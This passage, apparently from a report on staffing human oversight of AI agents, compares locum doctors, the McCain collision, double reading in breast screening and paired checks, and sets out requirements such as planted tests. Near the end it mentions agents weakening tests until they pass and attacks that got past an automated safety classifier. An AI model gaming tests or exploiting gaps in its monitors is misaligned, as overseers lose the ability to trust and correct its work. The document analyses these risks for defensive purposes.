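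Death rates were somewhat higher at hospitals that rarely used locums (temporary doctors). Blumenthal told Harvard Medical School that these hospitals may be remote or short of money, or may lack a good system for helping locums settle in. If the last explanation is right, hospitals get better at using substitutes with practice, and an organisation that uses a substitute reviewer once a year has more reason to worry than one that does so every week.

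People who work alongside substitutes are less positive about them. In the national survey *Locum doctors in English general practices*, practices generally rated locums' care as about the same as or worse than that of permanent doctors. Larger practices were more likely to say that locums were worse at following the practice's policies and reporting incidents. These are opinions, and clinical staff and other staff disagreed on many of the questions. But the complaint about reporting matters for AI oversight because a substitute may correctly reject an agent's change without knowing that anyone wanted it reported.

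### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

Early on 21 August 2017, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain was approaching Singapore through one of the busiest shipping lanes in the world. According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, the captain saw at 5:19 a.m. that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time. He ordered the crew to move the speed controls to the console next to the helmsman, but someone moved the steering as well.

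The helmsman found that he could no longer steer and reported a failure. The steering still worked, but from the other console. The captain then ordered the ship to slow down. The throttles for the two propeller shafts were not linked, so the sailor at the second console slowed only one shaft, and the other continued at 20 knots for another 68 seconds. The ship turned left across the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC. The crew regained control too late to avoid the tanker. The ships collided at about 5:24, and ten sailors died.

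Three members of the bridge team were on loan from a cruiser, the Antietam, which was under repair and had a significantly different steering system. According to Navy Times' *Sailors driving the McCain were not qualified to be on watch* (2017), two of the three had never qualified for their posts on the McCain. The roster listed them as qualified, but the dates next to their names were the dates they had arrived.

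It is still unclear who transferred the steering. According to *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's summary of the official investigations, the sailor at the second console and a supervisor both reported that they were transferring only the speed controls. Both were on loan. The captain had signed the supervisor's qualification card on the day the supervisor came aboard. The sailor had completed the qualification requirements eight weeks before the collision, but they didn't include demonstrating how to transfer control between consoles.

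Both had been on the ship for about three months. That would normally be plenty of time to learn the equipment, but it had not prepared them for an operation the crew seldom needed. Someone who reviews an AI agent's work could similarly click "approve" for three months without learning how to stop the agent.

The ship's own crew understood the system little better. The senior officer responsible for training standards did not know how to transfer control properly, Navy Times reports. The helmsman wrongly thought that the emergency button would send the steering to a station at the back of the ship. The written procedures did not explain how to move steering from one bridge console to another. The 14 people on the bridge had also averaged about five hours' rest in the previous 24 hours, so fatigue may have contributed.

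The equipment made the mistake easier to make. In the mode the ship was using, one console could take control without confirmation from the other, while the computer-assisted mode required action at both. According to gCaptain, the NTSB found that the design of the touch-screen controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors". The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to poor training and inadequate procedures.

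Regular sailors with the same training might well have moved the steering too, so it would be a mistake to blame the collision only on substitutes. The case is better evidence that a check can fail when nobody on duty has practised a rare operation on the equipment they are using, and that borrowing people makes this more likely.

It also helps explain why locums did so well. Much of what a doctor knows about pneumonia is as useful in one hospital as in another, and the nurses know how the local systems work. On the McCain, the missing knowledge concerned one console, and hardly anyone nearby could supply it. A substitute reviewer who understands code well could be in either position. If "pause" stops every agent in their usual tool but only one in the tool they have just taken over, they may believe they have stopped an attack while most of it continues. A colleague who knew the tool could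 correct them in seconds.

### Long familiarity with one AI system

Familiarity with the thing being checked has two opposing effects. A reviewer who has seen hundreds of an agent's changes should notice an unusual one more quickly, which means higher sensitivity. But if nearly all those changes were fine, the reviewer's threshold for flagging a change may also rise, as it can after a long run of harmless approval requests.

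A reviewer's lower expectation of problems can outweigh their improved skill. Suppose the earlier reviewer with d′ = 2, who catches 84% of bad outputs when 2% are bad, stays with one agent for six months. They get better at telling good outputs from bad (d′ = 2.5), but they notice so few problems that they come to believe only 0.5% of outputs are bad. If mistakes are as serious as before, the threshold that seems best to them is now about 1.8, and they catch only 75% of bad outputs.

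Replacing this reviewer with a newcomer would bring the catch rate back to 84%, but it would also raise the false-alarm rate from about 4% to 16%. Correcting the experienced reviewer's belief about the error rate would be better, because they would then catch 89% of bad outputs with 11% false alarms. Planted tests can help if the organisation tells reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Rotation is a cruder remedy because it removes the reviewer's experience as well as their mistaken belief.

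Some reasons for going easy on a familiar system are unrelated to error rates. A reviewer who approved the agent's design last month may have to admit their own mistake to object to its consequences now. A new reviewer is better for that problem, even if they know less about the system.

The same question arises when auditors return to a factory or inspectors return to a drug plant. If an auditor reports ten violations on the first visit and four on the third, familiarity may have dulled their scrutiny or the factory may have fixed what they found, and comparing the two visits can't show which. A fair test would compare factories that are all on their third visit, some with the same auditor as before and others with a new one, ideally assigned at random. A software team would need the same design, because an agent's output may also improve as its users learn to give it clearer instructions.

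Long use of AI may also weaken reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues argue that it erodes the skills that oversight requires. They draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to step in when the machine fails. A developer who has written no code for a year may become less able to spot problems in an agent's code.

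Mitchell and colleagues cite research on lost skills and reduced vigilance in several fields. Some of it, such as early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, is far removed from a reviewer's job. They also cite an analysis of real conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less well aligned with reality. The users tended to rate these conversations favourably. That is a good reason not to judge a long-serving reviewer's scrutiny by their satisfaction with the system, although the study was not about professional reviewers.

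Mitchell and colleagues' remedies include rotation policies to protect attention and separate measures to preserve skill. Separating the two makes sense because moving a developer from one coding agent to another may help them pay closer attention, but it won't restore a skill they have stopped using. They need to do some of the work themselves to regain it.

An organisation could test both ideas at once by randomly assigning ten reviewers either to stay with one agent for six months or to change agents every month, then planting the same kinds of error in the work they all review at the end. Telling 90% from 80% would again take about 199 tests in each group, or 40 per reviewer, and somewhat more if the reviewers differ a lot. To measure lost skill, it could also ask everyone to find errors in code without AI at the start and at the end. If the reviewers who stayed with one agent did worse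 only on that agent's work, that would suggest misplaced trust. If both groups got worse at the unaided task, changing agents would not be enough to preserve their skill.

A reviewer's familiarity with an agent can also become outdated when a developer replaces the model behind it. The reviewer still trusts the agent because of the old model's record, but some of what they know about its typical mistakes no longer applies. The best time to plant extra tests is therefore just after an update, even for a reviewer who has used the product for years.

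### What to rotate and what a substitute needs to know

The evidence favours keeping teams and tools stable and, if an organisation rotates anything, rotating which agent or project each person checks. The crew studies are small, but they suggest that strangers do worse at first. The Air Force result is a reason not to keep the same pair together indefinitely. The McCain collision shows the risk of moving people to unfamiliar equipment. The main reason to rotate what people check is to limit misplaced trust, so an organisation should test whether it has that problem before it accepts the drawbacks of regular newcomers.

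Rotation should also stay within a reviewer's field. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their expertise. A security specialist who moves from one agent's network code to another's brings a fresh perspective and still knows what to look for, which they wouldn't if they moved to medical software.

How often to rotate reviewers depends on how quickly they learn a system and how quickly their scrutiny then fades. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of bad outputs during the first two weeks with a new agent and 90% after that, but then loses half a percentage point each week as they grow used to it. Someone who changes agents every four weeks averages about 80%, because they spend half their time learning. Someone who changes every 13 weeks averages about 85%, and someone who changes once a year averages about 77%. If scrutiny doesn't fade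 at all, the reviewer who stays for a year averages 89%, and rotating more often only lowers the average.

Moving people one at a time is also safer. If five reviewers start with a new agent on the same day, every check for the next two weeks depends on a newcomer. If one of the five is replaced every two or three weeks, the team rarely has more than one newcomer, and the others can explain what is normal.

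A substitute who covers for a single night can't acquire that knowledge in time, so the organisation has to decide what is essential. The McCain collision suggests starting with the controls. John Richardson, then the head of the US Navy, told reporters that a ship must train and certify borrowed sailors, "accounting for any differences in configuration", before they operate its equipment. The equivalent for a reviewer of AI is to practise stopping a test agent on the actual system, confirming that it has stopped, and taking control from a colleague and handing it back. An hour of this practice prepares a substitute better than a qualification from another team does, and perhaps better than three months of routine approvals.

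The substitute also needs to know what the agent may do without asking, which suspicions are unresolved, and whom to call, preferably someone they have worked with before. They don't need the agent's whole history, and may check more carefully without it. They should also be allowed to work more slowly than the regular reviewer. The locums' patients stayed in hospital almost half a day longer, and a substitute who has to keep the regular reviewer's pace will have no time to look up what they don't know. If the work can wait, the organisation can leave the riskiest approvals for the regular reviewer and give the substitute a shorter queue.

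## What a second reviewer adds

Sometimes the reviewer on duty will be new, tired or filling in for someone else. An organisation can depend less on that reviewer by having a second person check the same output, as the EU's AI Act requires for some biometric identifications. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the two reviewers miss the same errors.

### The chance that both miss an error

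Suppose either of two reviewers can stop an output by objecting. If each misses a share m of bad outputs, and their misses are independent, together they miss m² of them. With m = 0.3, the pair misses 9% of bad outputs, compared with 30% for one reviewer.

In practice, misses tend to coincide. The correlation ρ measures how strongly:

ρ = (P(both miss) − m²) / (m(1 − m))

The top line is the excess of joint misses over what independent reviewers would produce, and the bottom line is the largest that excess can be. Rearranging gives the pair's miss rate:

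P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.4, this is 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21, or about 17%. That is much better than the 30% for one reviewer, but nearly twice the 9% for two independent reviewers. At ρ = 1 the second reviewer adds nothing.

A correlation of 0.4 doesn't require the reviewers to influence each other. Suppose half of the bad outputs are obvious, and each reviewer misses only 1% of them, while the other half are well hidden, and each misses 59%. Each reviewer then misses 30% overall. Even if the two work in separate rooms, about 35% of the hidden bad outputs will get past both of them, which is about 17% of all bad outputs.

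Stopping an output when either reviewer objects also raises the false-alarm rate. Two independent reviewers who each wrongly stop 5% of good outputs will together stop nearly 10%. Requiring both to object would lower that rate, but two reviewers who each miss 30% of bad outputs would then catch only 49% of them, compared with 70% for either one alone.

### Pairs from the roster of five

On the earlier roster of five, a randomly chosen reviewer misses 24% of dangerous outputs on average, and the weakest misses 70%. If reviewers' misses are independent, the ten possible pairs miss 4.4% on average, ranging from 0.5% for the two best reviewers to 14% for the two weakest.

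Pairing narrows the range so much because the weakest reviewer never decides alone. Even if the two reviewers' misses overlapped as much as possible, each pair would miss only what its better member misses, which is 10% on average and 20% for the worst pair.

With a second reviewer, oversight still depends on who is on duty. If reviewers' misses are independent, the four pairs that include the weakest reviewer account for 80% of everything that gets through. Always pairing that person with the best reviewer would keep the pair's miss rate at 3.5%, but the organisation would first have to find out who the weakest reviewer is.

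Working conditions can make two reviewers more likely to miss the same problems. Two maintainers who learned to review code from the same checklist will tend to skip the same files. If an approval screen shows only the name of a script, neither reviewer can see what the script does, and bringing in a different colleague helps little because they would see the same screen. If both reviewers have watched an AI system be right for months, both are likely to check the same wrong output less carefully.

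These calculations all assume that people check as carefully in pairs as they do alone. If they check less carefully together, a pair can do worse than its better member would alone.

### Double reading in breast screening

Breast screening shows how much two reviewers' misses overlap in practice. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 screening examinations in the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each one without seeing the other's opinion, and either could recall the woman for further tests. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found another 82, but also raised 530 more false alarms.

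Of the cancers that came to light by the next screening round, the first readers caught 71% and the pairs caught 81%. If the second readers had been equally good and had missed cancers independently of the first readers, the pairs would have caught about 92%. The actual result implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two readers' misses. Some of these cancers had probably not yet formed when the women were screened, so no reader could have caught them. Coolen and colleagues also caution that radiologists might read differently if they had no second reader to catch what they missed.

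An earlier Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), followed eight radiologists through 106,093 examinations. Reading alone, the radiologists caught between 51.5% and 75.0% of cancers, averaging 63.9%. With double reading, the catch rate for the examinations each radiologist took part in ranged from 62.0% to 77.0% and averaged 68.6%.

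The gap between the highest and lowest fell from 23.5 points to 15. Some of that narrowing is a statistical effect, because each examination now counted towards two radiologists' results, so each result was based on more cases and chance affected it less. The benefit also depended on who the second reader was. Two breast specialists found 25 of the 37 extra cancers that double reading detected.

Duijm and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if two radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays, had replaced the second radiologist. The catch rate would have been 75.2%, but this arrangement would also have recalled 1.96% of women instead of 1.36%. A lower threshold for recalling women, rather than the radiographers' different training, could therefore explain much of the gain.

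England limits false alarms by sending disagreements to arbitration, in which a third reader or a group decides. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 women. The first reader flagged 4.8% of them for recall, and at least one of the two readers flagged 6.2%. After arbitration, 4.1% were recalled, fewer than the first reader alone had flagged. Second readers still found 627 cancers that first readers had missed, out of 7,055 found in total. These were smaller and less aggressive on average, so finding them may have mattered less than the number suggests.

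*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, a smaller study of 28,636 women, reports 148 cancers found by double reading and 137 by single reading. That gain of 8% is in line with the larger studies. The difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance.

### Whether the second reader sees the first verdict

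A second reader who knows the first reader's decision may go along with it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared English screening centres that hide the first decision with centres that show it. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader also recalled her 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had not recalled her, visibility made no difference.

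The second finding is mildly reassuring for AI oversight, since a second reviewer usually sees that a colleague has approved something. But nearly all first decisions in screening are "no recall", so seeing one gives the second reader little new information. An approval from a respected colleague on a difficult change might influence a second reviewer more.

De Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, found that second readers in 83,265 Scottish examinations agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than they were. Pairs that agreed more did not find measurably fewer cancers, although many pairs had read too few examinations for a reliable comparison.

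Cooper and colleagues also found no clear effect on cancer detection from hiding the first reviewer's decision, but they cite a Dutch study, without arbitration, in which programmes caught 83% of cancers with hidden decisions and 76% with visible ones. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict and name until the second has decided takes a software team almost no effort, so even this mixed evidence is enough to recommend it.

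### Double checks of medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines before giving them to a patient, but the evidence for this rule is weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies, only three of which were of good quality. One of the three linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule. No study examined harm to patients.

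The results may be poor partly because the second nurse often doesn't check independently. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, practice ranges from independent verification to "primed" confirmation, in which one nurse tells the other what to expect. Two signatures on a record don't show which kind took place. The review also lists interruptions, heavy workloads and having no second nurse available as common obstacles.

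*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* tested checks that were meant to be independent in a randomised simulation, where 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines with planted errors. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%. If the nurses' misses had been unrelated, double checks would have caught about 89%. Double checking added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

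The average hides a large difference between nurses:

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

For the less experienced nurses, the drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. They seem to have relied on their partner. Their error detection was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task.

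A modest amount of loafing can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. With ρ = 0.4, two people who each miss 30% when working alone miss 17% together. If sharing the job raises each person's miss rate to 45%, the pair will miss 30%, the same as one person working alone, while the organisation pays two people. A team can check for this by comparing the same reviewers' miss rates on planted tests when they work alone and when they know a colleague will also check.

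### Two-person crews and wrong automated advice

Nurses check other people's work, whereas Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether a second person helps when a machine makes the mistakes. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs in a simple flight simulation. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and to points on a map. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

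On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either. If both members of a pair had checked independently and as well as someone working alone, the pairs should have missed about 0.6 events and followed about 1.8 wrong instructions. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment was large enough to detect improvements of that size.

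A companion experiment suggests why. Students without an automated aid missed an average of 0.18 of six such events, while students with one missed 2.44. The events weren't hard to see, but people who relied on the aid stopped looking for them. Adding another person who relies on the same aid doesn't correct this.

The two members of each pair had different roles, which limits the comparison. Only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to solve while monitoring the screen. A co-pilot with nothing else to do might have caught more, but a second reviewer in a real organisation usually has other work too.

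Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions, or displaying the word "Verify" next to each one, had no significant effect. Training that explained automation bias and the errors it causes reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but it didn't help them notice events the aid failed to announce.

### The Tempe crash of 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but had not correctly predicted her path. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but had been looking at a phone and looked back at the road only about a second before the crash.

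Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record how the system was performing. It then switched to a single operator, but went back to two when it resumed testing after the crash.

A second operator might not have seen Herzberg in time to save her, because that person would have had a computer to attend to, much like the co-pilots with their multiplication problems. But they would have had the whole trip to notice that the driver was looking at a phone. The formula for joint misses covers only the reviewers' checks of the machine's output, so it leaves out the chance that a second reviewer will notice that the first has stopped checking. Two people who approve an agent's actions from separate homes lose that chance, although they may check more independently.

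### An automated check as the second reviewer

The second reviewer can also be a program. In the Anthropic experiment that tested people on dangerous commands, the classifier behind auto mode judged the same 1,053 commands. Anthropic's figures show how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
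| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, or 5% (95% confidence interval: about 2% to 11%). They would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been independent of the classifier's decisions. They therefore did worst on the commands the classifier missed, although the overall correlation between their misses and the classifier's was only about 0.09.

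The classifier alone catches 89.0% of the commands, the testers alone catch 13.6%, and the two together catch 89.6%. For commands like these, it hardly matters which tester is on duty, because the testers add only 0.6 percentage points to the classifier's catch rate.

A better human reviewer could still add a lot. Someone who caught 80% of the commands the classifier allowed would raise the combined catch rate to about 98%. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers are worth having alongside a classifier should therefore plant errors the classifier is known to miss. A reviewer's overall catch rate would be misleading, since most of their catches would duplicate the classifier's.

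The table combines decisions that people and the classifier made separately, so it doesn't show how they would perform together. A developer who knows that a classifier has already passed a command may read it less carefully, as the students with an automated aid did. But someone who sees only a few requests a day may read each one more carefully. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so the user has to start checking just when the agent has repeatedly tried something that looked risky.

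Screening programmes are considering a similar combination. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates from a simulation that replacing the second reader with Google's AI system would raise cancer detection by 17.7% and cut reading time by 32%. The actual benefit depends on what people do when they disagree with the AI. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, human arbiters settled disagreements in a sample of 50,000 women. They overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but also some of its recalls of women who were later found to have cancer. Adding an AI reader can therefore make the result depend on the arbiter instead of the second reader.

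Using two AI reviewers would avoid depending on who is on duty, but they may miss more of the same problems than two people do. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared reviews of 82 scientific papers by people and by three AI models from different companies. The overlap between two AI reviewers' criticisms was 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers could list at most five criticisms per paper, which may have led them to the same main points. About a quarter of their criticisms were ones no human raised, so a person and an AI model may complement each other better than two people or two AI models would.

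A single classifier also has the same gaps for every user. An agent that finds one can use it repeatedly until developers fix it, whereas a trick that fools one person may fail with the next. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found attacks that got past auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

The largest gap may be in errors that the classifier wasn't designed to find. Anthropic built it to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. An agent can also misunderstand the task, weaken a test until it passes, or write code with a subtle flaw, all without running a command that the classifier would block. The experiment didn't measure how well people or the classifier catch these errors. If the classifier misses all of them, the pair misses as many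 as the human reviewer would alone, and the outcome depends on who is on duty as much as it would without the classifier.

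## Requirements for a check that works whoever is on duty

An automated check makes oversight depend less on the reviewer, but only for errors the check can detect. For other errors, an organisation needs rules about the reviewers, and the law so far provides few.

### What the EU's AI Act will require, and when

The AI Act's main rules on human oversight, in Articles 14 and 26, do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses of AI that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and education. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the listed uses now have until 2 December 2027. AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices, has until 2 August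 2028. The amended *Article 113* postpones whole sections of the Act, so Article 26 is delayed along with Article 14.

Article 14 is mainly about the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output, and stop the system in a safe state.

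The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

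For one use, identifying people remotely (for example, by matching a face in camera footage), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Where EU or national lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate, they can waive it for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues from the draft Act that two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgements, and that a third would help. This is true when people vote, but the Act lets either person block a match by withholding confirmation, and a veto works with two people as long as they don't miss the same errors.

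Until December 2027, the nearest thing in EU law to a general duty of human oversight comes from data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a machine makes alone. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) explains that regulators and the EU's Court of Justice expect a person in the process to have real influence over the outcome. An AI agent that maintains a company's software would usually fall outside both these rules and those that apply from December 2027.

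### What the Act leaves open

Neither article limits how long a reviewer may work or how many outputs one person may check. Article 26 applies to anyone the deployer assigns, so a substitute also needs the necessary competence. But the Act sets no test for competence and lets deployers organise their own staff. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the lack of rules on organisational oversight and its duration. They think the individual reviewer is the weakest link and could be left with too much of the burden.

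General employment law fills a little of this gap. The EU's Working Time Directive normally guarantees 11 hours of rest a day and limits the working week to an average of 48 hours. But it is meant to protect workers' health, and a reviewer could approve 500 requests in one night without breaching it.

It is also unclear how a deployer would prove its reviewers are competent. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes alternatives ranging from a checklist to an experiment. A checklist might cover whether someone has told the reviewer about automation bias and whether a stop button exists. In an experiment, reviewers would watch the system for a set time while testers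 recorded whether the reviewers noticed errors and stepped in.

The checklist takes little effort, but every reviewer on a roster could pass it and still catch very little. Langer and colleagues suggest running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results, so for a roster it would be safer to start with a short experiment. Langer and colleagues also point out that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and that after an incident a company could defend whatever it had done as the best available option.

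### Rules for nuclear operators, pilots and remote supervisors

Older industries regulate the person on duty in much more detail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets limits for the people who run reactors through its 2008 fatigue rule and its licensing rules. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airline pilots through a 2012 rule on duty hours for passenger flights and separate rules on recent experience.

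| | Nuclear plant operators | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time on duty | 16 hours in any 24, and 72 in any seven days | 9 to 14 hours for a two-pilot crew, depending on the start time and number of flights |
| Rest between duties | Usually 10 hours | 10 hours, including a chance to sleep for 8 |
| Recent practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each quarter | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days |
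| Return after too little practice | 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction | Three supervised take-offs and landings |

The pilots' duty limit takes the body clock into account. A two-pilot crew that starts at 8 a.m. may work up to 14 hours, but one that starts at 1 a.m. may work only nine. The nuclear limit of 16 hours would allow a reviewer to work well past the tenth to twelfth hours, when radiologists' major errors peaked.

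The rules on practice are more useful for AI. A nuclear operator's licence covers a particular plant, so an experienced operator from elsewhere can't fill in for a night. Licensed operators also take an operating test every year. Airlines may not pair two pilots who are new to an aircraft type, since at least one must have 75 hours of regular airline flying in it. A software team could adopt a similar rule against leaving two newcomers in charge of the same agent.

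Remote supervisors of driverless cars are closer to reviewers of AI. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off a vehicle or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. If the vehicle loses its radio link to the supervisor, it must put itself into a state of minimal risk, for instance by stopping in a safe place with its hazard lights on. Unlike the AI Act's oversight articles, the law therefore provides for moments when no human can respond.

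### Laux's case for organised distrust

Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that any overseer may be incompetent or badly motivated. The idea comes from democratic theory. Democracies hold regular elections and let courts review government actions, so citizens can trust the system without relying on officeholders to be good.

Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI. Institutions should justify using a system and show that its oversight works, limit how long auditors serve, and have groups rather than individuals decide. They should also divide powers between oversight bodies, let affected people appeal, and publish how oversight performs. Laux wrote mainly about public bodies, but most of these principles would work in a company.

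Laux supports the proposal with argument rather than an experiment, and expects every principle that applies to a given kind of overseer to reduce the harm from bad incentives. Laux is less certain about the effect on competence. Limiting auditors' terms may reduce their competence, because they need time to learn a system, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of competence.

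Organised distrust is most useful for deciding who tests the reviewers, although it doesn't by itself make them able to spot a backdoor at 4 a.m. A manager who needs the agent's work finished has a reason to make the tests easy. Someone else should run them, and a different person should take over that job from time to time.

### Nine requirements

The requirements below draw on the evidence about individual differences, fatigue, handovers and paired checks. Each has a measure so that an organisation can tell whether it has met the requirement, and each has a drawback.

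| Requirement | Measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum catch rate for the weakest reviewer and shift | Catch rate and false-alarm rate by reviewer and by shift | More false alarms, or a smaller roster |
| Qualification before duty, substitutes included | Practice errors caught, and time taken to stop a test agent | Training time |
| Planted tests spread over people and hours | Tests per reviewer, by day and by night | Reviewers' time, and more false alarms |
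| A cap on approvals per reviewer | Catch rate early and late in a shift | Longer waits, or more staff |
| Written conditions for stopping the AI | Share of staged emergencies in which the reviewer stops it | Needless stops |
| A structured handover | Share of open questions that the next reviewer follows up | Overlapping paid time |
| A second independent check for irreversible actions | Share of planted errors that both reviewers miss | Twice the reviewing time, and delay |
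| Random assignment, with results logged by reviewer | Share of outputs that a computer assigned | Less matching of work to expertise |
| A safe default when no qualified reviewer is free | Share of unanswered requests that the system blocks in a drill | Lost working time for the agent |

### A minimum for everyone on the roster

The minimum standard has to apply to each reviewer and each shift. A standard for the team's average would allow very weak reviewers, as in the earlier roster of five, and the weakest one could be on duty every night.

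A minimum catch rate also needs a maximum false-alarm rate, or reviewers could meet the minimum by rejecting everything. Even honest reviewers will object more often if the minimum rises and their skill doesn't. A reviewer with a sensitivity of d′ = 2 can catch 80% of bad outputs while wrongly rejecting 12% of good ones, but catching 90% would double the false-alarm rate to 24%. An organisation that wants to catch 90% should expect to train its reviewers further or accept more delayed work.

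Ten planted errors are enough for a first screening. If the organisation removes from duty anyone who catches five or fewer, a reviewer with a true catch rate of 90% will almost never fail. A reviewer with a 70% rate will fail about 15% of the time, and one with a 50% rate about 62% of the time. Two rounds would identify about 86% of reviewers with a 50% rate. Proving that everyone is above 80% takes far more tests (see the earlier sample sizes), so most organisations will only be able to rule out very poor performance.

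Substitutes should pass the same screening and practise stopping a test agent before they cover a shift. The nuclear rule on recent practice suggests repeating these steps after a long absence. Langer and colleagues also ask whether to retest after system updates and staff changes. The drawback is that a manager can't ask just any colleague to step in, so the organisation has to train substitutes in advance.

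### Planted tests and the objections to them

Errors planted in everyday work show more about what reviewers actually do than a qualifying test, which shows what they can do when they know they are being tested. This holds only if the planted errors reach every reviewer at all hours. Mitchell and colleagues propose that missing a planted error should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They list this among the measures that still work when a reviewer's own judgement has declined, since a tired person may not notice that they need a rest.

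Retraining should depend on a longer record than one missed test, because even a reviewer who catches 90% of tests will sometimes miss one. A short break takes little time and could follow every miss.

Airport security has used planted tests for years. EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted the weapon. With AI agents, the planted item must be harmless even if the reviewer approves it. The software can display a dangerous command without running it, as in Anthropic's experiment.

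Planted tests may make errors seem more common than they are. Suppose the earlier reviewer, with d′ = 2, checks real outputs of which one in 1,000 is bad. With no tests, the reviewer's best threshold is about 2.5, which catches 31% of bad outputs. If the organisation adds ten planted errors per 1,000 outputs, and the reviewer minds missing those as much as missing real ones, the best threshold falls to about 1.3. The catch rate rises to 76%, but the false-alarm rate rises from under 1% to about 10%.

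For every 1,000 real outputs, the reviewer would raise about 90 more false alarms, and the chance of catching a single bad output would rise by 45 percentage points. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 200 times as serious as a false alarm, which may well be true of a backdoor in a payment system but not of a clumsy sentence in a newsletter. The measured catch rate also holds only while the tests continue, since reviewers who stop seeing errors will probably raise their thresholds for objecting again.

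Reviewers can also learn to game the tests. They may recognise the style of the planted errors, warn each other, or look hard for that type of error and neglect others. Mitchell and colleagues refer to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Organisations can reduce the problem by basing tests on real past errors and changing them often. They should also compare test results with the real errors that surface later. If someone catches every planted error but misses most of the real ones, the tests are too easy to recognise.

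The tests are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could reuse the results to decide on pay or dismissals. The results can't be fully anonymous, because someone has to know who needs training. But the organisation can show individual results only to the person who runs the tests, and agree with staff beforehand what consequences they may have. EDPS warns against making reviewers scapegoats for failures caused by bad tools or procedures. If four of five reviewers miss the same planted error, the cause is more likely to be the screen or the instructions than carelessness.

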